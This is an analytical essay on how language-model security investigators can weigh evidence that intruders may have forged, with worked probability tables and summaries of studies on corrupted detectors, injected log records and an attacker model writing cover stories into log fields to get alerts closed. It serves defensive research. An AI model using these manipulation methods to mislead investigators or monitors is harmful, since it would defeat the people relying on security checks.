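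Wang and colleagues carried out real break-ins over a network, and the evidence included erased traces and a disguised service. But their descriptions of the ten scenarios include no mention of evidence planted to blame someone else or suggest a false cause. The scores therefore measure how well models investigate, and we can learn little from them about how much false evidence would mislead the models.

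One result suggests that the models might be vulnerable to manipulated alerts. They reliably found problems that the alerts pointed to, but struggled to search the disk for intrusions that had raised no alert. An attacker who could trigger misleading alerts, or corrupt the detection tool that produces them, might therefore influence where a model looks as well as what it concludes. Researchers could measure this by giving the models the same disks with false alerts added and counting how often their conclusions change.

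## How can forging cost enter a language model's scoring of hypotheses?

Knowing who could have written each record helps only if it changes how much the record counts. No established standard covers this for language models. The following procedure combines methods from several studies, none of which tested the whole of it:

1. Software labels each field of a record with who could have written it.
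2. It groups the artifacts that one capability could forge.
3. Investigators give each group a range for *f* under each hypothesis.
4. The language model proposes hypotheses and estimates how probable each artifact would be under each one if nobody had forged it.
5. Ordinary code combines these numbers into a score.
6. The code reports which conclusions hold across the whole range of *f*.
7. If none does, the code abstains or requests a record that would be harder to forge.

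The model's role is to read the records and suggest explanations, which recent models do fairly well. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 988 sets of inconclusive evidence and had another language model compare the resulting hypotheses. On problems from IT operations, hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above a reference set derived from experts' reports.

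Models are less reliable at combining evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally violate Bayes' theorem when they update beliefs from evidence in a prompt. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow the theorem more closely. This weakness may therefore shrink, but a few lines of code can already apply the theorem exactly.

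The nearest precedent for this division of work is *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method in which a language model estimates a likelihood for each piece of evidence separately and a fixed formula combines the estimates with an explicit prior. Before combining them, *LEAP* clusters evidence that is duplicated or shares a source. Someone investigating a break-in would instead have to cluster evidence that the same intruder could forge, because one intruder could alter the records of two different programs on the same server. *LEAP* also weights each item by its role and tempers the likelihoods. Tempering normally means raising a likelihood to a power, as Poh and colleagues did for fingerprints, which does not cap how strongly a forgeable record can support a hypothesis.

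### Who wrote each field

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, show how the first step could work for cloud logs. They put a decoy storage bucket with fake financial files in an Amazon cloud account. No legitimate work uses the bucket, so any access is suspicious, and a language-model agent investigates it. They divide the fields of each log entry into two sets:

| Who determines the value | Fields |
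|---|---|
| The cloud provider, from the authenticated request | Time, source address, access key, account identity, bucket, type of event, error code |
| The client that sent the request | Name of the requested file, and the client software's description of itself |

An intruder can write almost anything in the second set. The system therefore groups events into sessions by four fields from the first set (address, key, identity and bucket), so that nothing an intruder writes can change the grouping. Intruders can still change it through their actions. In one of ten test scenarios, the attacker listed the files and then waited 20 minutes before downloading any. The system closes a session after 15 idle minutes, so the agent reported two unrelated incidents. Switching to another source address would presumably also have split the session.

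The system uses this distinction only for grouping and assigns no weight to any field. Manivannan and Alharthi specify further protections, such as shortening client-supplied text and marking it as data before the model reads it, but they did not build them. By their own scoring, their system fully reconstructed nine of the ten scenarios, but they did not compare it with any other system. They list six earlier systems, none of which treated telemetry as untrusted. An investigator that explicitly scored forging cost would therefore apparently be new.

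One label for a whole record would often be too coarse. In the company's sign-in log, the identity provider sets the time and the account, but it may recognise a device by an identifier that the device sends. An employee could make a familiar laptop look new by withholding the identifier, while an outsider would find it harder to make a new device look familiar. The label should therefore include which false values someone could produce.

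### The company's case in numbers

The three easy artifacts (the command history, the timestamps and the initials) still have probability 0.6 each if the employee did it (I) and 0.02 each if an outsider did (O). The chance that an outsider forged the whole set, now written *f*(O), is still 0.3. The three hard artifacts (the kernel event, the tap record and the sign-in log) each have probability 0.05 under I and 0.5 under O. The chance that a guilty employee falsified all three, *f*(I), is 0.01. All the figures are invented, and the prior odds are even.

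| | Three easy artifacts | Three hard artifacts | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed to forge the set | The employee's account | Administrator rights over the kernel sensor's records, the tap and the identity provider | |
| Probability under I, ignoring forgery | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 0.05³ = 0.000125 | |
| Probability under O, ignoring forgery | 0.02³ = 0.000008 | 0.5³ = 0.125 | |
| **Naive score** | 27,000 to 1 for I | 1,000 to 1 for O | **27 to 1 for I** |
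| Probability under I, with forgery | 0.216 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101 | |
| Probability under O, with forgery | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.000008 ≈ 0.3 | 0.125 | |
| **Adjusted score** | 1.4 to 1 for O | 12 to 1 for O | **17 to 1 for O** |

The adjusted score applies the mixture formula derived earlier once to each group, which is enough to reverse the result.

The hard artifacts come from three separate systems, but we treat them as a group because one administrator might control all three. If we gave each its own forging probability of 0.01 and multiplied the ratios, the artifacts would favour O by about 590 to 1 instead of 12 to 1.

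The table also makes the doubtful assumption that the hard artifacts arise by accident independently. A guilty employee might have worked from home on a new laptop, using their own remote-access program, and that one cause could explain all three records. If such accidents always came together, the probability of the set under I would rise from about 0.01 to 0.06, and the adjusted score would fall to about 3 to 1 for O. The model should look for shared innocent causes when it proposes hypotheses, because code that receives only six separate likelihoods cannot find them.

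### Which values of f change the answer

When both forging probabilities are much larger than the chance of three accidents, the adjusted score is approximately:

odds for O ≈ (0.125 / 0.216) × *f*(O) / *f*(I) ≈ 0.58 × *f*(O) / *f*(I)

The outsider is ahead as long as *f*(O) is more than about 1.7 times *f*(I). If *f*(I) stays at 0.01, the employee moves ahead when *f*(O) drops below about 0.017. If *f*(O) stays at 0.3, the employee moves ahead when *f*(I) rises above about 0.17.

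| *f*(O), easy set | *f*(I) = 0.001 | *f*(I) = 0.01 | *f*(I) = 0.05 | *f*(I) = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 to 1 for O | 1.7 to 1 for I | 9 to 1 for I | 19 to 1 for I |
| 0.1 | 51 to 1 for O | 6 to 1 for O | 1.2 to 1 for O | 1.9 to 1 for I |
| 0.3 | 154 to 1 for O | 17 to 1 for O | 3.5 to 1 for O | 1.6 to 1 for O |
| 0.5 | 257 to 1 for O | 29 to 1 for O | 6 to 1 for O | 2.6 to 1 for O |

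The last column matters because the employee could have staged an outsider's theft without falsifying any record, a possibility that an *f*(I) of 0.01 leaves out. If we add the 10 percent chance of staging used earlier for the kernel event, the total is about 0.11, and the score at *f*(O) = 0.3 falls from 17:1 to 1.6:1.

Suppose the investigators agree that *f*(O) is between 0.1 and 0.5 and that *f*(I), including staging, is between 0.01 and 0.11. The score ranges from 1.9:1 for the employee to 29:1 for the outsider. Because that range doesn't consistently favor either one, the code should abstain and request another record. If tracing the unfamiliar device made staging much less plausible and lowered the upper bound of *f*(I) to 0.02, the score would range from 2.9:1 to 29:1 for the outsider. The whole range would then favor the outsider, but 2.9:1 is not enough to accuse anyone.

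The estimates of how often the artifacts appear by accident, 0.02 and 0.05, have almost no effect on these results. They depend mainly on whether an outsider with the password was more likely to plant evidence than a guilty employee was to fake or stage the outside records. Investigators also have the least data for this comparison.

A language model could suggest ranges for *f*, but they would probably be too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested models that gave 95 percent intervals for population statistics, and the true values fell outside those intervals far more than 5 percent of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but extra reasoning did not consistently help. Widening the intervals based on the model's past errors did. Investigators could do the same for *f* only if they had cases in which they knew who had forged what, and they rarely have such cases. It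 is therefore safer for people to set the ranges, using the list of who had access to what, and to write down their reasons.

### Counting the same forgery twice

A model that proposes hypotheses will often generate one in which someone planted the evidence. That is reasonable, but if the code also discounts the likelihoods for forgery, it counts the possibility of forgery twice.

An outsider might have planted the evidence, so "an outsider planted the evidence" is a branch of O. With even starting odds, O has a probability of 0.5. If *f*(O) is 0.3, the planting branch gets 0.15 and the branch without planting gets 0.35. The easy set is certain in the first branch and has a probability of 0.000008 in the second. Its weighted average probability under O is therefore 0.3, as in the table, because splitting the hypothesis is the same calculation as discounting the likelihood.

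If the code does both, it also raises the probability of the easy set in the branch *without* planting to 0.3:

P(easy set | O) = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51

The score becomes 29 to 1 for the outsider instead of 17 to 1. In effect, the code has raised *f*(O) from 0.3 to 0.51 without any new information about the intruder.

Giving the three hypotheses equal starting probabilities is a worse mistake. It assigns two thirds of the probability to an outsider before any evidence is considered, and half of that to an outsider who plants evidence. Even without a second discount, the score would be about 57 to 1. When the model proposes a planting hypothesis, the code should treat it as a branch of the outsider hypothesis and take its probability from *f*. The same applies to "the employee staged an outsider's theft", which is a branch of I.

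A separate branch is useful when planting predicts something else investigators can look for, such as traces of an editing tool. They can then test planting like any other hypothesis, as long as the likelihoods in the other branch are not discounted. Similarly, if tracing the device is the reason for lowering *f*(I), the code must not also score the trace as a seventh artifact.

### Four ways to tell the system about forging cost

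| Design | How forging cost enters | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | A general warning that intruders can alter some records | Quick to add | The model decides how much to discount |
| Labels beside each record | A note of who could have written each field | The model can use the labels when it decides where to search | The model may ignore or misuse them |
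| Numerical weights outside the model | Values of *f* for each group, applied by code | People can inspect the calculation and vary *f* | Somebody has to choose *f* and link each claim to the right records |
| Exclusion of forgeable records | The model never sees them | False text in those records cannot affect the model | True evidence disappears as well |

The evidence on instructions is discouraging, though it comes mostly from small models. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave models four-choice questions with a hint attributed to some source. When the source was described as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the hint still raised the odds on the suggested answer by a factor of about 1.6. When ordinary hints appeared in a mock web passage, a warning not to trust the passage weakened their effect but did not remove it. The models moved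 away from an answer when told that it was wrong. An instruction about a particular claim may work better than a general warning about its source, but an investigator who already knew which claims were false would not need the model to assess them.

In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), asking gpt-oss-20b to judge the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers also made little difference, raising the score from 85.03 to 85.19. Zhong and colleagues found that adding structured analytic skills had mixed effects that depended on the model.

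Labels give the model more specific information, but it may not weight evidence in proportion to the reliability they state. Guo and colleagues gave models hints about the answers to questions and varied the stated accuracy of the hints' source from 0 to 100 percent. By Bayes' theorem, going from 5 to 95 percent should multiply the odds on the suggested answer by about 360. The actual factor was about 4.3 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models also moved towards hints from a source described as right 25 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing on a four-choice question. The study used models with 2 to 4 billion parameters because each question required hundreds of repeated answers, and larger models may do better.

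*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested a simpler label on 15 model configurations, including recent commercial models. Each model estimated the probability of a statement, then received a new sentence introduced either as something it had learned or as something "someone said". The second wording reduced the change in probability by 2 to 9 percentage points in 13 of the 15 configurations. But in many configurations it also made the models more likely to move the probability in the wrong direction, as though a report of a fact were evidence against it. An investigator would make the same mistake by treating an easily forged record as proof of a frame-up. Jhang's data don't include a correct size for each change, so we can't tell whether the models discounted hearsay too much or too little.

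Repetition is another problem. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models clearly prefer sources with higher presumed credibility when documents conflict. According to Jhang, that preference reverses when a less credible source's claim appears several times. An intruder with one account can repeat a false claim in every file the account can write to. Even if every file is labeled correctly, the model might still favor the false claim because it appears more often.

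A model can fail to estimate how reliable a source is, or it can make the estimate and fail to use it. Reliability labels can correct only the first failure. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates the two by attributing altered answers to real news sites with independent reliability ratings. Jhang reports that the models recognised reliable sources little better than chance and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

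None of these experiments tested forging cost itself. Such a test would need to give a model the same claim in forms that differ in who could have produced them. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) sets up a similar comparison by giving an agent either a sentence anyone could type, saying that the agent is running in a protected environment, or a cryptographic proof that only the hardware should be able to produce. Investigators could build a similar test from log entries.

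If forgeable records are excluded, it doesn't matter how well the model follows labels on them. When Pasquini and colleagues masked the fields outsiders could write to, all their attacks failed. In the company's case, removing the easy set leaves a score of 12 to 1 for the outsider, close to the 17 to 1 from weighting. But in many cases nearly all the evidence is forgeable, and Fujiyama and Shamim's strictest policy confirmed none of the observed findings. Exclusion also hides contradictions between records, which can expose tampering. Manivannan and Alharthi argue that a string an attacker planted should still appear in the report, because suppressing evidence is a failure too.

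Numerical weights applied outside the model seem the best basis for the final score, because the score then doesn't depend on whether the model follows a warning. Labels can still help the model select which records to compare. This judgment draws on separate experiments, none of which compared all four designs on the same cases.

### Attaching the weight to the right record

Before the code can look up outside weights for scoring, the model has to identify the records that support each claim. Agents often fail to identify these records.

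The main tests in *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models as agents on ten of the benchmark's 56 reconstructed intrusions. The agents searched the logs and wrote reports in which every claim had to cite records. On average, they retrieved enough evidence for 44.3 percent of the attack actions that the logs could establish, but cited enough for only 25.0 percent. Part of the difficulty is that, with all logs available, 70.1 percent of these actions needed at least two records to support them.

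Suppose an agent claims that the remote-access program started the copying script. The kernel event might identify the script's parent only by a process number, and an entry in an application log might link that number to the remote-access program. Someone who can edit the application log can lead the agent to name the wrong program without touching the kernel event. The claim is therefore only as hard to forge as the weakest record it depends on, and an agent that cites only the kernel event would give the claim far too much weight.

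The records an agent cites can also change when its overall performance barely does. *APTInvestBench* tested agents with the network logs removed. Among actions that the remaining logs could still establish, the share with enough citations fell only from 27.5 to 25.9 percent. Yet the new reports no longer supported 35.5 percent of the actions that the earlier reports had supported. For 27.3 percent of these losses, the agent had again retrieved sufficient evidence but failed to cite it. A score based on citations could therefore change between two investigations of the same break-in for reasons unrelated to forging cost.

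A citation can also look correct without being verifiable. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used saved logs from agents in a simulated bank. An agent might make a transfer and cite "in-3" as its source, but the citation shows where the account number came from only if something links "in-3" to a particular record. Two language models were asked which record each citation referred to, first without a table linking identifiers to records and then with it. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could identify the record without the table.

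| The 28 cases that needed the table | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers without the table | 26 | 21 |
| Of those, answers that happened to be right | 22 | 12 |
| Abstentions without the table | 2 | 7 |
| Correct, supported answers with the table | 24 | 21 |

An ordinary accuracy test would have counted 22 of Sonnet's guesses as correct. Comparing its answers with a second model's would have missed 11 of them, because both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. With the table, each model still got 15 of the full 64 cases wrong. A short program that matched text and looked up identifiers got all 64 right with or without the table, because it abstained when the link was missing.

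The scoring code should therefore give every record a permanent identifier at collection and store with it a label for each field showing who could have written that field. The model cites identifiers, and the code looks up the labels and weights. If the code can't resolve an identifier, or if the cited records don't establish the claim, it gives the claim no score. The code can easily check whether an identifier resolves, but checking whether the records establish a claim requires rules for what each kind of claim needs. Wang, Li and colleagues had to write and review such rules for every action in their benchmark.

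### Choosing the next record

When no conclusion holds across the range of *f*, the system has to decide what evidence to request next. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a model of human reasoning that could help. In it, a language model proposes and revises hypotheses, code calculates how well each fits the evidence, and the system asks the questions that best distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. For a break-in, the answer should also come from a source that none of the suspects could have falsified.

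The ranges roughly indicate which record would help most. In the company's case, *f*(O) varied by a factor of 5 and *f*(I) by a factor of 11, so tracing the device could narrow the score more than further argument about whether the intruder would forge timestamps. But an intact backup showing that the script did not exist that afternoon would settle whether the timestamps were false. The choice of record also depends on how likely each one is to exist and to be conclusive.

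The new record also has its own errors. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) checks security tools' claims against evidence that the tools cannot influence. It warns that if the independent source is noisy, the checker inherits its errors, so investigators have to measure that source's accuracy too.

Asking the model to reconsider the same evidence is a poor substitute for a new record. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five ways of organising an agent that decides whether to dismiss security alerts. An agent that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. An agent that wrote and answered its own checking questions corrected 25 errors but made 132 correct decisions wrong. They therefore designed a system in which a separate judge can request another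 round of searching before it closes an alert.

The agents also treated an empty search as a reason to dismiss an alert. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88 percent of the alerts from real attacks. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong place, so the code should score a missing record only after checking that the search covered the right machine and time and that the sensor was recording then.

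## Does it help when the scheme is tested against forged evidence?

The two most relevant studies test a simpler, related idea rather than explicit weights based on how hard evidence is to forge. They check claims against evidence that the attacker supposedly cannot alter. In one study the claims come from security tools that someone may have corrupted, and in the other they come from a language model filling gaps in damaged logs. Either check would resemble comparing the files on the company's server with the network tap's records.

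### Four detectors, up to three of them wrong

In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Yuchen Zhang gave language models a label and a confidence from each of four detectors, programs that classify network traffic. The models had to classify each flow (the record of one connection) as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. Without tampering, three detectors were right more than 99 percent of the time. The fourth, which could only call a flow normal or anomalous, was right 81 percent of the time.

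Zhang then replaced the outputs of one, two or three detectors with the same wrong answer. Attacks were labeled harmless, and harmless flows were labeled as a randomly chosen attack. Each false output had a confidence typical of that detector's correct answers, so the confidence did not reveal which outputs were false. In some tests the same detectors stayed corrupted for a whole block of flows, and in others the corrupted detectors changed from flow to flow. The ranges below cover both kinds of test.

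| Who decides | No detector corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no check | 1.00 | 0.64–0.72 | 0.29–0.34 | 0.07–0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no check | 0.97 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.16–0.21 | 0.00 |
| Vote weighted by past accuracy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.07 |
| Qwen with an independent check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Llama with an independent check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.84 |
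| Fixed rule with an independent check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80–0.83 |
| The independent check alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These accuracies count an abstention as an error. With one or two corrupted detectors, most of the unchecked models' errors were abstentions. With three, they accepted the false label on roughly half of the flows. Asking them to reason step by step helped Llama when one detector was wrong, but with three wrong it made both models accept the false label more often, and accuracy never rose above 0.13.

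The models' explanations suggest why. The models cited a conflict between tools in 94 percent of their explanations for abstaining on corrupted evidence, even where three of the four tools agreed. In 95 percent of their explanations for accepting a false label, they cited the number of tools that agreed, which an attacker controls by corrupting detectors.

A single corrupted detector mostly caused the models to abstain. Qwen 7B abstained on 1 percent of flows when the detector's reported confidence was 0.5, and on 13 percent when it was 0.99. A 14-billion-parameter version abstained more often at every confidence level. Abstention may be enough for an intruder who only wants to avoid being identified.

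Zhang's independent check ignores the detectors and uses 82 measurements of the flow itself. It compares them with known examples of each type of traffic:

score for a type = distance to the nearest example of any other type / distance to the nearest example of this type

A score above 1 means the flow resembles this type more than any other. The detectors still vote with equal weights, and the system ignores their reported confidence. If they disagree too much, or the check contradicts the vote, the system tests the two leading types. A fixed rule chooses the type with the higher score if that score is above 1, and otherwise abstains. In another version, a language model receives the scores and makes the decision.

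With three detectors corrupted, the check raised the models' accuracy from at most 0.08 to between 0.84 and 0.88. But the check alone was right in every condition, as the last row of the table shows, so an investigator who ignored all four detectors would have done best. The experiment shows that models can use a clean source when most of the others are false. It provides much less evidence about how well they combine sources that are all somewhat doubtful, which is what investigators usually have after a break-in.

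### Why a fixed rule usually did better than the model

With two corrupted detectors, the rule was right every time, while the models lost 8 to 11 points. The models did better than the rule only with three corrupted detectors, when the rule abstained more often, and the difference was statistically clear in just one of four comparisons.

Zhang traced many of the models' errors to misreading. In an earlier version of the system, the models accepted the corrupted label on 307 flows that the system had referred to them. The check supported the correct type on all 307, but 88 percent of the explanations described it as supporting the wrong one. The rule used the same number and never adopted a corrupted label. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites two other studies in which models recognised cues about the source or reliability of evidence without necessarily using them.

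Stating the result in words, such as "supports DoS", removed nearly all of these errors. Zhang wrote that version after seeing where the models had failed, and treats its success as a hypothesis to check in a new test. Even so, an investigator loses little by giving a model a plain statement instead of a ratio to interpret.

In a pilot test, when the model was given a combined probability calculated from the detectors' outputs, it followed the corrupted majority on nearly every flow with three corrupted detectors. The probability contained no new evidence, but it looked like a confident summary. The scoring code described earlier should therefore not feed its running score back to the model as if it were another record.

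### Weights learned from agreement

The earlier version also weighted the detectors by their estimated reliability, and this made it worse. It used the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how often each source is wrong by comparing it with the others, without knowing the right answers. The method works well when sources make mistakes independently. When one detector was corrupted for a whole block of flows, Dawid–Skene alone reached an accuracy of 1.00.

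The method failed when two detectors were corrupted in the same way for a whole block. The two always agreed with each other, so the method estimated that they were almost never wrong. As a result, the true type was among the two leading candidates for only 60 percent of flows, compared with 99.5 percent under equal weights. The independent check received only those two candidates, so it could not recover the true type in the other flows. The fixed rule's accuracy was 0.77 with these weights and 1.00 without them.

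Weights based on accuracy in clean tests have a related weakness. The standard weight for an honest, independent source is

weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

which Zhang capped at 8. On the accuracies measured in the study, the two best detectors would each get 8, the third about 5 and the weakest about 1.5. An attacker who corrupted the two best would control 16 of about 22 units. That is why the vote weighted by past accuracy survived one corrupted detector but did little better than chance between two sides when there were two.

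A detector's accuracy doesn't show how hard its output is to forge. A detector that is right 99.998 percent of the time may run on a server that half the company's administrators can change. In the mixture formula, its accidental errors belong in *g* and the possibility of corruption belongs in *f*. An attacker who has corrupted two sources can make them agree, so their agreement doesn't mean they were harder to corrupt. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, proposes checking whether a system's metrics, traces and logs are consistent, but cautions that correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong.

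### When the independent check makes mistakes

Zhang next lowered the check's accuracy to between 0.90 and 0.59 by giving 5 to 30 percent of its reference examples the wrong type. The effect depended on how many detectors were corrupted.

When at most one detector was corrupted, the system repeated the check's mistakes. It overruled four correct detectors because one faulty check disagreed with them. Adding the check as a fifth voter instead kept accuracy at 0.98 or higher, because the detectors could outvote it. With two or three detectors corrupted, the system did better than the five-way vote. At three, accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.52 as the noise increased for the version with a language model, and from 0.27 to 0.07 for the vote. The language model also helped more with an imperfect check than with a perfect one, beating the fixed rule by 3 to 11 points.

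So the better procedure depends on how many detectors someone has corrupted, which the investigator does not know. An explicit *f* could express that uncertainty. Suppose all four detectors classify a flow as harmless, but the check, which is wrong one time in ten in either direction, classifies it as an attack. The check's result is nine times as likely if the flow is an attack as if it is harmless. Let *f* be the chance that someone corrupted all four detectors if the flow is an attack, and ignore the detectors' honest mistakes. The detectors' results are then 1/*f* times as likely if the flow is harmless as if it is an attack.

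At *f* = 0.01 they outweigh the check, and the odds are 11 to 1 that the flow is harmless. At *f* = 0.3 the check outweighs them, and the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favor of the check's result. The same calculation therefore works like a vote when corruption is unlikely and follows the check when corruption is likely. These figures are invented and Zhang did not test such a rule, but his results show why a fixed choice between the two procedures is unsatisfactory.

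### Matching proposed steps to surviving records

*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to a different problem, reconstructing an attack after the intruder has erased some of the records. For example, investigators might know that an intruder got in through a web server and that a system process later contacted an outside address, but have no records of what happened in between. A language model can easily invent a plausible link between the two events, and HunterAgent is designed to separate invented links from supported ones.

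The model may only propose steps that follow a fixed format and involve a process, a file, a network connection or a Windows registry entry. Code discards malformed proposals and steps that happen before their cause. It then searches the surviving telemetry for a record with the same identifiers. A proposed connection must match a recorded one in addresses, ports, protocol and approximate time. A proposed process must match in program, user and start time, and have a consistent chain of parent processes.

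A matched step counts as verified and costs nothing. An unmatched step becomes a lead, and the code charges it a cost that rises with its distance from known attack techniques and with an implausible delay. This cost measures how speculative a step is and has nothing to do with what an attacker would spend to forge it. A path may continue while

total cost ≤ B × (1 + 0.25 × number of unmatched steps)

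To set *B*, the team removed single records of harmless activity, had the system reconstruct them, and chose the value that covered 99 percent of the reconstructions. On their own dataset *B* is 3.7, and an unmatched step in their case study added 1.84 to the path's total. At that rate, a path could contain four unmatched steps, which total 7.36, before a fifth exceeded the limit of 7.4. When no path stays within the limit, the system stops and reports that the evidence is insufficient.

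The main tests used three public datasets and one from the team's own test network, with 30 percent of the targeted log records suppressed. HunterAgent's precision, the share of its reported steps that were real, was 90 to 92 percent, and its recall was 79 to 83 percent. An ordinary agent with the same model and equivalent search tools had similar recall but only 46 to 49 percent precision. In the results table, HunterAgent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is on average 26.7 points higher than that agent's and 17.1 points higher than that of KAIROS, the best system without a language model. The paper's introduction and conclusion give larger leads of 28.4 and 19.0 points, which the table does not support.

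In the most useful comparison, the model reviewed its own proposed steps instead of having code match them against outside records. Precision fell to between 64 and 68 percent. The same model proposed the steps in both versions, so nearly all of the difference must come from checking them against outside records.

These tests cover missing evidence much more than false evidence. For the public datasets, the team edited the records after the event in four ways, none of which adds a record of something that never happened. Three delete records, including one that the team calls falsifying parent processes, and the fourth shifts timestamps.

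### One matching record is enough

Zhao and colleagues tested fabricated records separately, on one public dataset. The attacker knew how HunterAgent worked and added false network records equal to 5 percent of the day's total on the target machine. The false records matched connections the model might propose. Other tests dropped process-start records, or slowed the machine to make suspicious delays look more normal.

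| Condition | Precision | Recall | Searches stopped for lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of log records suppressed | 90.4% | 81.5% | 15.3% |
| The same, with false network records | 81.7% | 80.4% | 17.1% |
| The same, with 30% of process-start records dropped | 84.5% | 65.7% | 41.0% |
| The same, with both | 76.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| The same, with the machine slowed | 86.0% | 78.6% | 19.5% |
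| 70% of log records suppressed, no other attack | 84.0% | 27.3% | 95.7% |

Adding false network records reduced precision more than any other single attack except dropping half of the process-start records. The odds that a reported step was real fell from about 9.4:1 to about 4.5:1. Recall barely changed and the system stopped only slightly more often, so an investigator would have had little sign that anything was wrong. Suppressing 70 percent of the logs reduced precision less, and the system nearly always stopped, which signaled a problem.

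The weakness is visible in the matching rule, which joins the sources with OR. A match in any one source counts as verified, so an attacker only has to forge the easiest one. The paper credits cross-checking between sources with limiting the damage, but the published rule does not require a second source to agree. The small number of false records may have limited the damage instead.

Requiring every source to match would make a false step harder to forge but lose many true ones. Suppose two sources each still hold the record of a real connection with an independent probability of 0.7. Accepting a match in either finds 91 percent of real connections, while requiring both finds 49 percent. The added protection is not worth that loss when the purpose is to investigate damaged logs. It might be better to keep accepting single matches but label each step with how hard its matching source is to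 forge. A connection supported only by the server's log would then remain doubtful, and one supported by the tap would count for more.

HunterAgent sorts its output into verified steps and inferred leads. The paper calls the verified steps court-admissible physical evidence, but that description is too strong for a step based on a single editable record.

### What has to stay honest

Zhang assumes that the attacker controls what the detectors report but cannot alter the raw traffic measurements, the labels identifying which detector produced each report, or the model's instructions. Zhao and colleagues let the attacker erase logs and falsify names and times on the machine, and in the extra tests the attacker can also inject records into one channel. They assume that at least one independent source outside the attacker's control survives at the relevant level of the system.

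One honest source is enough to confirm true steps, but a false step can still pass if it matches a single dishonest source. "Verified" is therefore a safe label only if every source the rule accepts is honest. This means HunterAgent's stated assumption protects recall better than precision.

An attacker who knew Zhang's scheme would change the traffic rather than tamper with the detectors. Someone stealing files chooses when and how much to send, and could try to make the transfer resemble harmless flows. The independent check uses the same measurements as three of the four detectors, so one change could mislead them all. The check belongs in a separate group with a high forging cost when the attacker has broken into the detection software, but when the attacker is the person sending the traffic, it belongs in the same group as the detectors and its forging cost may be very low. Zhang acknowledges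 that his check is independent of corrupted tools but not of this kind of evasion.

The attacker could also tamper with the examples that the check compares flows against. Zhang's noise was random, but an attacker with access to the examples would do better to relabel only those that resemble the planned attack. The check's average accuracy might then hardly change, so testing it on ordinary traffic would not reveal the problem.

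HunterAgent cannot use a source that the attacker has destroyed. If someone who controls the kernel removes every relevant source, the system should stop, but this gives an intruder who expects to be identified a reason to destroy as much as possible. An investigator should record what caused the stop, since evidence that a sensor was deliberately disabled can still help show who had the access needed to disable it.

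### Older models and simulated tampering

Both studies have weaknesses that limit how far we can trust their exact figures. Zhang's models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and newer or larger ones may misread a check less often. HunterAgent's main results use a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. With two open models of about 70 billion parameters, its precision on one dataset fell only from 90 to about 85 percent, while recall fell from 82 to about 73. The matching code apparently makes up for some of a weaker model's bad proposals, but it can't supply good ones the model fails to make. Using a stronger model would not fix the problem with the OR rule.

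The corruption in Zhang's study followed a fixed procedure and did not adapt to the defence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a thoughtful attacker would do more damage. It found that models adopt a source's errors more often when they already find the wrong answer plausible, so tests that insert arbitrary wrong values can miss the most dangerous cases. For example, a false record that blames an employee with a known grievance might do more harm than one that blames somebody at random.

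HunterAgent's own dataset has a further problem. In one passage, the paper names a trace collected by the hypervisor as the surviving source in that test, but elsewhere it says that the same trace supplied the correct answers and that no tested system saw it. If the system did check its steps against the trace, its score on this dataset is partly circular. Its scores on the public datasets do not depend on the trace and are about as high.

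No one has published an independent replication of either study. Newer benchmarks are not a substitute, since *APTInvestBench*, from Wang and colleagues, varies which logs investigators collect and keep but includes no forged logs.

### Newer tests with attackers who adapt

A November 2026 test in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) comes closer to a real contest between attacker and defender. It simulated a company with 35 log sources, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. Language models decided which security alerts to close. Another language model played the attacker and wrote cover stories into fields that a real attacker could control, such as a command line or a written justification. After each attempt, its only feedback was whether the alert was closed, and it then tried again.

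Direct instructions to the model almost never worked, but cover stories did, such as a claim that a team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. The smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, closed the alerts for 19 of 46 attacks without any manipulation. The attacker got it to close 22 percent of the rest at the first attempt and 56 percent within eight attempts. A fixed policy that let the model close an alert only if its confidence was high and a separately calculated risk score was not high reduced the 56 percent to 30 percent. For Gemini 4, the policy reduced the attacker's success rate from 17 percent to 8 percent.

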